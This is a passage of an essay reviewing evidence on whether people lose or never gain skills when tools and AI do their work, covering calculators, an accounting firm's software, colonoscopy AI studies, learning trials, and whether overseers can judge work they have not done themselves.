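In the 1970s, teachers and parents feared that children with calculators would never learn arithmetic. Researchers could test this by giving calculators to some classes and withholding them from others. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils improved. The one exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

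Aimee Ellington pooled 54 later studies in 2003. When pupils used calculators in both lessons and tests, their calculation and problem-solving improved. When they used calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, but calculators had not hindered their skills. The second result is more relevant here because it measures unaided performance.

These pupils' skill probably held up because their teachers went on teaching arithmetic. The trials compared lessons with and without calculators, and many lasted only weeks, so they provide little evidence about adults who use a calculator for forty years after leaving school. Krakauer's model suggests that the order of learning matters for those adults. Someone who masters arithmetic first can rely heavily on a calculator and still work by hand decades later, while someone who has a calculator from the start never builds the skill.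 The fourth-grade result fits this, but one exception in one review is weak evidence.

Krakauer also argues that people keep their skill only if the tool they use is transparent, meaning that they can rebuild in their heads what it does. He uses this to explain why maps help people learn and satellite navigation doesn't. The idea is harder to apply to calculators, which show no more of their working than a navigation system does. Pupils can still rebuild the arithmetic, because a teacher has shown them another way to reach the same answer. If that is enough to make a calculator transparent, then transparency depends on teaching as well as on the tool.

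### The accounting firm that forgot

Researchers in the classroom studies planned when students would be without a calculator, but an accounting firm in northern Europe had no such plan. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues came across the case by accident in 2016, while interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general. They called the firm, which had nearly 1,000 employees, AccComp and gave its staff pseudonyms too.

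Some of the firm's accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value every year. The country's accounting and tax rules have different methods for calculating this loss, called depreciation. Accountants must record the difference each year, because a mismatch that builds up over several years is difficult to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so people learn the work mainly by doing it.

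In 2008 the firm bought software that did nearly all of this work. The accountants entered the price of each asset and a method of depreciation, and the software produced a finished report that looked exactly like the tax form. It made no errors that anyone noticed, and questions from the tax authority, once routine, almost stopped. The software could also show how it made its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at this. They were legally responsible for the reports, yet they began to submit them without checking. When the tax authority did ask something, one accountant, Mary, pasted in the answer the software suggested.

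The managers had seen some risk of this. They appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and pass the knowledge on, but they only encouraged the others to train and never tested them. Another accountant, Amy, recalled that her attention drifted in the internal sessions because the software had already worked everything out.

In 2015 senior managers replaced the firm's separate programs with a single system that had no special functions for fixed assets. They did not realise how much the accountants relied on the old software. The accountant with the outside training disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax authority began asking why the figures in the firm's balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, which the old software had recorded automatically. Amy said the staff hadn't really known that it did this or that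 anyone needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the reports in time to avoid sanctions, but one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures now.

The staff then had to relearn the work. They studied old client files and took apart spreadsheets from the retired software to see how it had reached its results. The firm ran workshops, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that withdrawing a system doesn't by itself restore the ability it displaced. AccComp's two years of hard work support this, and also show that people can recover a skill if they have time, records and somebody to ask.

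The evidence is 25 mostly retrospective interviews with 16 people, and nobody measured the accountants' skills before or after. Some of the loss was probably never-skilling, since Amy and Mary joined around the time the software arrived and never learned to handle difficult cases. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, had handled such cases before but now felt unsure how to do so. The tax authority and clients also found real errors, so the account doesn't depend only on memory.

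It is less clear whether the firm made a mistake. For seven years the software saved time and reduced errors. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered it highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. The firm could have kept the time savings and avoided most of the trouble by having someone do a few cases by hand each year, but it saw no reason to because nothing was going wrong.

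### Misjudging one's own decline

People are poor at noticing their own loss of skill. Dinerstein (2025), in *When AI Takes Over*, describes experiments from the paper *(Inaccurate) Beliefs about Skill Decay*. Online volunteers learned to translate Latin, predict the output of computer code, or trace a line with a mouse whose directions were reversed. After a break of one to three weeks, they guessed how well they would do and then repeated the task.

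The volunteers expected their skills to decline but underestimated how much. On average they predicted 47% of their actual decline in Latin, 41% in coding and 72% in tracing. Neither the length of the break nor their initial skill reliably affected the error. Older volunteers lost more and were less aware of it. In a further experiment, people made one prediction straight after learning and another two weeks later, just before the test. The second was more accurate but still underestimated the loss by 36%.

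In another experiment, people predicted how much somebody else would forget. Their predictions were considerably more accurate than those people made about themselves, but still too optimistic. So part of the error comes from wishful thinking about oneself, and the rest comes from misunderstanding how forgetting works. People based their forecasts mainly on a person's best performance, although average performance and age were also good predictors.

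These volunteers were beginners who had just learned an unfamiliar task. An accountant or a pilot with decades of experience may forget more slowly and judge the loss better, or may judge it worse because they are attached to being an expert. Research on ageing gives some reason to expect the same error outside the laboratory. *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?* (2020) found that older people tend to underestimate how far their abilities have declined. An employer who wants to know whether its overseers are still competent should therefore test them without the tool, not just ask them.

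### When the loss does harm

The cases differ in how often the tool lets people down, whether they can tell, and whether they keep practising.

| | How often the tool fails | Can the user see the failure? | Does practice continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators in school | Rarely, apart from typing errors | Often, if the user can estimate the answer | Yes, in lessons |
| Satellite navigation | Occasionally | Usually | Little, for heavy users |
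| Cockpit automation | Rarely | Usually, but the cause may be unclear | Some hand-flying, hardly any unaided navigation |
| Accounting software | Almost never in seven years, until withdrawal | No | No |

A tool that rarely fails does less damage, but it also gives people less practice and less reason to stay alert. Bainbridge had already described this as one of the ironies of automation. In Park and colleagues' model, periodic breakdowns of the AI system leave people with 2.7 times as much ability, because each breakdown makes them do the work themselves. That figure comes from a simulation and follows largely from the assumption that people learn by doing. A firm could get the same benefit by switching good software off on a day it chooses, so it would be foolish to buy worse software for this reason.

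Continued practice helps, but it doesn't fully explain which skills last. Few of the 747 pilots practised without any aids, yet they still flew well by hand. They had learned that skill so thoroughly that it needed little upkeep, whereas navigation required them to keep thinking about the next step. For reading and arithmetic, regular use seems to matter. A German study retested the same adults after three and a half years, and The 74, an education news site, reports that those who used these skills more than average showed no decline up to the age of 65, when the data ended. Those who used them little peaked in their early thirties. As with the PISA students, though, weak readers may choose to read less.

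The visibility of a failure may matter most for oversight. A driver whose screen goes blank knows that she needs another way home, and a pupil who can estimate will distrust a calculator that gives 4,000 for 8 times 50. At AccComp, the accountants could not tell from the page that entries were missing, and the tax authority and the clients had to find them. Without those outside checks, the mismatch would have kept growing.

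The harm done by losing a skill also depends on how much time people have to recover. AccComp's accountants had months to relearn their work, with old files and consultants to help them, while the crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes.

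## Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

People who let AI answer for them while they are still learning a task usually do it worse once the AI is gone. Researchers have found this in randomised trials with school pupils, programmers and online volunteers. The evidence that AI makes experts lose skills is much weaker. It comes mainly from one study of doctors in Poland, and later studies in Norway and Japan found no such loss. Some people have become better at working without AI after using it.

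Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies' records cover millions of conversations but don't show whether anyone learned anything. The experiments that do measure learning have had at most about a thousand participants each. So nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across a whole population.

### Experienced doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyse the same video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

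Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often doctors found adenomas before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, and the main comparison included only colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

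That is a fall of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true change could be slight or large. Bengio and colleagues reported this result as a decline of about 6%. Relative to the starting rate, the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients.

The comparison can show that detection fell but not why, because other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. *Augmentation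 or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible cause.

The results from the days with AI also raise doubts. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than their unaided rate before it arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. Yet in 20 earlier trials, such tools had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated the benefit because the doctors in the comparison groups were also using AI on other days and losing skill. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

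The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop that could be chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since an ordinary run of results usually follows an unusually good one. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

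Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did almost half of their examinations without AI, and losing a fifth of their ability in three months would be surprisingly fast with that much practice. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the tool was off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI watch each frame less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to determine "whether this effect is genuine".

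The closest thing to a replication is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is a rougher measure than the adenoma detection rate because doctors estimate the size by eye and no laboratory confirms what the polyp is.

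| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group did detectably better or worse after using AI than before.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a moderate loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. AI had not helped them, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and final stages, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage.

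Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the final test, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with it and days without it. The harm might therefore disappear soon after people stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. But doctors at a Japanese centre also did some examinations with AI and some without, and Taishi Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), that study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving without AI, and the others did not change significantly.

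*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls it reassuring but notes that all the data came from one centre and that the team included developers of the AI tool. Over three years, ordinary experience could also have offset a small loss of skill. Some evidence even suggests that AI can help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it evaluated only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences between individuals.

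The Polish finding is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it doesn't establish that experts lose skill. In the news article *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) is more confident that deskilling has begun in medicine. Lenharo also cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills from relying too much on AI. The survey shows how common the fear is, but it is weak evidence of actual skill loss because people are poor judges of their own decline.

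### Programmers learning something new

Experiments on learners test for never-skilling (failing to gain a skill) rather than deskilling (losing one). In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution, while the other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

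The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks around two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. Programmers learned less with AI whether they had only a few years of experience or more than seven.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors during the tasks, typically three instead of one, and had to fix them themselves. Some of those errors occur only when a programmer has misunderstood how Trio works. Debugging is also the skill that matters most for supervising AI-written code. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison of question types in advance, so it is weaker evidence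 than the overall score.

They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six patterns of use.

| How people used the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
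| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those who worked without it. Those who kept asking it to fix or check their code learned least and took longest. People who copied the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the AI, so the two who scored 86% may already have been more curious or more able.

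The experiment took about an hour, and the programmers didn't need Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, an older model that only answered questions in a chat window. They expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents that do most of the work. InfoQ (2026) reports the writer Tom Smykowski's objection that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right, and the result is weak evidence about whether someone who already knows Trio would forget it.

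An earlier experiment with beginners found no harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), some learners wrote programs with an AI code generator and others wrote them alone. Both groups then modified working programs by hand. The AI group scored 66% and the other group 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group went back to working by hand after each task with AI, which may be why they did no worse than the other group.

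### School pupils and online volunteers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes and used four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some pupils practised with their textbooks and notes, some with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutor, also based on GPT-4, that gave hints instead of solutions.

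Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with textbooks, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Many had relied on it instead of doing the work themselves. Pupils with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about as well as the textbook group in the exam. The tutor prevented most or all of the harm, but there is no sign that it taught pupils more than a textbook did. Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have looked very successful.

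The hints may be only part of the explanation. Teachers had also given the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The plain chatbot often got the problems wrong, so some pupils may have learned wrong methods from it. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would reduce this harm but might make asking for the answer more tempting.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant the solutions so that it wouldn't give wrong answers. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In one, some people worked through 12 fraction problems with the assistant, while others worked alone. Participants could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone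 three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw that may have exaggerated this gap. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak solvers who worked alone but kept weak solvers who got their answers from AI. They repeated the experiment with more people and used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude. This time, former AI users solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping could now be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap. Former AI users answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

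A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget fractions, but those who worked alone had more practice and saw the correct answer after each mistake. AI users may also have become less patient. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they are capable of. The experiments don't test these explanations, but impatience would be a problem for an overseer even if no skill had faded, because checking a machine's work is often slow and dull.

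How people used the assistant mattered here too. In the repeated fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The two kinds of user had done about equally well on the initial test, so prior ability probably doesn't explain the gap, though motivation might.

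Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts. In a trial Fan describes, André Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

### Brain activity and self-reports

Two widely cited studies are weaker evidence because neither mainly measures what people can do alone. One is the essay experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used EEG to record electrical activity through the scalp while 54 people wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tool. Chatbot users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, and many couldn't quote from an essay they had just written.

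But we would expect people's brains to be less active when a tool does part of the work, and lower activity doesn't show that they will write worse later. Only 18 people returned for a later session in which chatbot users wrote without help and the unaided writers used the chatbot. People who can't remember an essay may still be able to write one, although forgetting it suggests that they gave the text little thought.

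Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used generative AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more for a task said they thought less critically about it, while those with more confidence in their own ability said they thought more. The survey did not test anyone's skill, so it is more useful as evidence about whether people check AI than about whether they still could. The link between trusting AI and thinking less could also be harmless, because people may sensibly trust AI more on routine tasks, which need less thought.

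### People who got better

The best evidence of a lasting benefit at work comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company. An AI system suggested replies during customer chats, and the agents decided whether to use them. With the AI's help, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and beginners improved the most.

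When the system broke down and the suggestions stopped, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they did before they started using it. The effect was larger among those who had used it longer and had followed its suggestions more closely. These agents seem to have learned from the AI, which had learned from the company's best agents.

The company didn't introduce the system at random, and outages were rare, so the chats during them may not have been typical. Speed is also only part of good service. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that following a machine's advice always makes people worse. Workers could learn from the suggestions because they were short, similar problems came up many times a day, and the customer's next message soon showed whether a reply had worked. A programmer who accepts a thousand lines of code has far less chance to learn from each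 line.

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of the board game Go, and superhuman Go programs later became available to everyone. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used one to judge 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of these moves had barely changed for decades, but it improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

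Professionals can't consult a program during official games, so this was an improvement in unaided performance. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, like the Polish study, but results had been stable for decades beforehand, which makes an unrelated cause less likely. Players may have memorised some of the programs' openings, which would raise their scores without making them better at unfamiliar positions. They also had unusually strong reasons to learn from the programs, because they still had to find their own moves in official games.

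### Effort, time and experience

The most plausible explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, but not when AI does it for them. The Turkish trial supports this idea best, because the researchers randomly assigned people to get answers or hints. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised replying with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a much smaller experiment, people who used a guided learning tool gained about half a standard deviation more than people with a plain assistant. That comparison doesn't show whether they would have learned as much without AI.

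The same AI system can help one person and harm another. Fan cites a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took tests without AI. Those who had been able to use an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the rest, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations benefited most, while those who had used AI to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

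Fan warns, however, that no trial has yet randomly assigned how much people think. Researchers can give people a tool that offers hints, but they can't make them think about the hints. People who ask for explanations may learn more because they are more motivated. It is therefore likely, but not established, that effort decides the outcome.

People may do less of the work themselves when AI help is cheaper. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then some could request its help, then everyone worked without it again. Average reward rose by 1.95 in the group with no AI, 1.66 in the group for whom help was expensive and 1.32 in the group for whom it was cheap. This order fits the idea, but the difference between the no-AI and cheap-AI groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

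More effort is not always better. In another trial that Fan describes, 329 students received feedback over a semester. Those whom the AI told what to change were much more likely to revise their work than those who got only questions meant to make them reflect, which beginners often didn't know what to do with. The customer-service agents also learned a great deal from ready-made answers. People can learn from a good example if they pay attention to it and soon have to use it again.

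The studies don't show that longer exposure to AI does more harm. Liu and colleagues found an effect in volunteers after 15 minutes, while Okumura and colleagues found none in doctors over three years. These studies tested different things, since the volunteers were missing practice and the doctors already had years of it. Detecting a slow loss would require a randomised trial that follows experts for years, and none of the studies here is one.

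Data from learning platforms cover longer periods, though they can't isolate the effect of AI. Fan cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a platform that adapts its lessons to each student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones, as they would if students were using AI to get answers without learning the material. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines competitive programmers and finds that newer users' practice has shifted towards patterns that resemble working with AI. Users improved less if they seemed to let AI replace their own work, but not if they seemed to use it as a supplement. The paper infers AI use from these patterns and doesn't claim to show that AI caused the shift.

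Experience alone doesn't decide the outcome either. Beginners learned less in the Turkish school but more in customer service. The best doctors in Japan improved, and the experienced doctors in Norway hardly changed. Experts have an advantage because they already have a skill that practice can maintain and can compare the AI's advice with what they know. But Fan points out that someone can be an expert in one task and a beginner in another. The programmers with more than seven years of experience were beginners at Trio, and AI held them back too. Never-skilling can therefore affect senior staff as well as trainees in professions where tools and methods change every few years.

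## Can people judge work they have never done?

People can often judge work they have never done, but they need something else in place of practice. A diner can tell that soup is too salty, and anyone who can multiply can check a multiplication. Through years of conversation with physicists, one sociologist learned to judge answers about gravitational-wave physics roughly as they do, without ever doing the physics. His judgement got worse when he saw them less. People without experience judge worst when something is missing from the work, or when nobody can say exactly what makes a decision good.

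The argument's second claim is that direct experience gives people the frames of reference they use to judge a machine. The studies of pilots, doctors and programmers mostly tested whether people could still do a task. An overseer has to judge whether a machine has done the task well, and someone might still be able to judge this after forgetting how to do the task.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

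The case that overseers need experience of the work they judge starts with tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. If experts can't fully describe what makes work good, they can't give an inexperienced overseer a complete checklist for judging it. *Knowing More than We Can Tell* (Hasselberger, 2017) discusses theories that extend the idea to ethics. On these theories, virtue is like skill in carpentry or sailing in that it comes from experience and can't be reduced to rules.

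Polanyi also described a medical student who watches a radiologist discuss chest X-rays. At first the student sees only ribs, a heart and some blotches, but after a few weeks he begins to see scars and signs of disease. A textbook alone would not have taught him this, but he didn't have to treat patients to learn it. He learned by looking at many cases while an expert discussed them. People who review scans that an AI system has already read also see many cases, but they may lack a teacher or any other way to find out that their first impression was wrong.

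The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how experience changes what people notice. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) explains their account in five stages. Novices follow explicit rules, and advanced beginners start to recognise patterns. Competent people choose a plan and use it to decide what to attend to and what to ignore. For proficient people the important features stand out, and experts usually know what to do without deliberating. A new nurse works through a checklist of vital signs, while an experienced one notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register anything.

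This account suggests why doing a task might teach more than watching it. Competent learners choose their own plans and begin to care how those plans turn out. Someone who approves a machine's plan makes fewer of the choices and may care less about the result. But psychologists dispute this account. Fernand Gobet argues that it badly underestimates the role of analysis, and that experts use patterns stored in memory to guide their search through possible next steps. If he is right, overseers might acquire many of those patterns by studying other people's cases, as chess players do with published games.

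Experience doesn't always produce good intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only where events are regular enough to learn from and feedback is good. A nurse often finds out within hours whether a patient got worse. Someone who forecasts politics ten years ahead gets little useful feedback, and may become more confident over a long career without becoming more skilled.

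### Practical wisdom and moral deskilling

Aristotle made a similar point about deciding how to act. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he observed that young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and people come to know particular situations only over time.

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that autonomous weapons could cause "moral deskilling", in which soldiers lose the ability to judge when force is justified. Soldiers learn this by making such decisions repeatedly, with guidance from people who already make them well, and they no longer get that practice if the weapons choose the targets. A human supervisor may still have the right to veto an attack, but Vallor argues that supervisors deserve this authority only if they have made decisions "of the very same or a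 similar kind". She thinks textbooks can't replace such practice and doubts that simulators can. Supervising may teach little too, because one person might watch hundreds of machines and have a fraction of a second to object.

Vallor also holds that losing moral skill would be bad even if machines made better decisions. The argument about oversight doesn't depend on this claim about the value of moral skill itself.

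Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor treats military virtue as entirely separate from ordinary virtue. If only war could teach people to judge war, civilian politicians could not oversee an army, and most modern soldiers would see too little fighting to learn how. Vallor's model of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Hovd points out that Thompson's family valued integrity and denounced racism, and that he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. His upbringing may have prepared him at least as much as the army did.

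Hovd is probably right that decency carries over from civilian life, but My Lai was an obvious atrocity. A supervisor deciding whether an attack on a warehouse would endanger too many civilians also has to know how such attacks usually turn out, which a good upbringing doesn't teach. Vallor's words "a similar kind" allow for experience gained elsewhere, so the disagreement is partly about how similar that experience has to be.

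Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that military virtues still guide decisions, which suggests that distance from the battlefield doesn't destroy those virtues. But these pilots still make decisions, so their conduct is weak evidence about people who supervise weapons that choose their own targets.

The philosophers Wood and Rebera think experienced people can oversee AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), they note that a targeting system may correctly identify a lawful target but miss a reason not to attack. Hovd retells a case of this kind from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan saw a girl of about five or six scouting for the Taliban. She was legally a combatant, but nobody on the team considered shooting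 her. They probably did not have to learn this restraint in combat.

Wood and Rebera add that if people could write such sensitivity down as rules, engineers would probably have built it into the machines. This is a weak reason to think that only people can have it, because machine-learning systems also learn from examples and can pick up patterns that nobody has spelled out.

### People who have never worked without AI

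Someone who has always worked with AI may also have a different idea of what is normal, much as Pyle feared for people who grow up with little wildlife. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named this effect "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. His fellow scientists compared fish stocks with those at the start of their careers, and because each generation started with fewer fish, they underestimated the total loss. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found the same pattern in 2005 among three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest.

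Similarly, accountants at the firm AccComp who had little experience of the job without the software, such as Amy, saw nothing wrong when the depreciation records stopped.

The comparison with fish is imperfect because scientists have few measurements of past fish stocks, whereas firms, hospitals and libraries hold vast amounts of work that people did before AI. A trainee can compare an AI-drafted contract with one from 2015. But old records help only people who consult them, and Pauly complained that his colleagues neglected the historical accounts they had. A finished contract also doesn't show which clauses its author considered and rejected.

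A new baseline can also be higher than the old one. If AI drafts contain fewer slips, people who grow up with them may notice a slip that a lawyer in 2015 would have let through. We can't tell from the fisheries evidence which effect will be larger.

### Learning by talking to practitioners

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) make the most direct challenge to the second claim. They distinguish the ability to do a kind of work from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the work as its practitioners do. People gain interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, without doing the work. Collins and Evans maintain that for technical judgements it can be as good as a practitioner's own understanding. Their examples include peer reviewers, managers of technical projects and sports coaches who never played.

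Harry Collins acquired this expertise himself. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments. Yet in 2000 he had a serious technical argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said a small prototype had already brought noise down to the necessary level, so the project only had to scale it up. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration as the planned detectors. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration might add noise, though he thought hard work would solve this.

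Overseers need to ask questions like that one. But Collins had based his case on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, so he still relied on someone who had done the work.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of Collins's understanding of the field. In the first, which excluded mathematics, he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions in writing. Nine other physicists then tried to identify Collins from the answers. Seven couldn't tell, and two chose the physicist.

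By the second test, in 2015, Collins had been spending much less time with the physicists. This time several groups answered eight questions, and several groups marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by social scientists new to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
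| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

The physicists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues. The astronomers worked in the same department as the physicists but did little better than the social scientists, so general training in science was a poor substitute for contact with this field. The newcomers gave everyone about the same mark, which means they couldn't tell experts from non-experts by reading the answers.

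Collins's own marking shows how a judge's knowledge goes out of date. He thought the physicists had given the wrong reason for building a future detector underground, but he was relying on an explanation that had been standard ten years earlier and had since changed. He had also lost track of the people. Soon after the first detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, he read emails from 45 project members and roughly knew only 20 of them. A few years before, he would have known about 40. He thought a few conversations could fill his technical gaps, but that learning whose opinion to trust takes years.

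These are tests of one man, who helped design them, but studies of larger groups support the same conclusion. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that judges couldn't distinguish people fully immersed in a group's language from people who also shared its practices. The researchers quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) say that in one case, colour-blind people passed as having normal colour vision.

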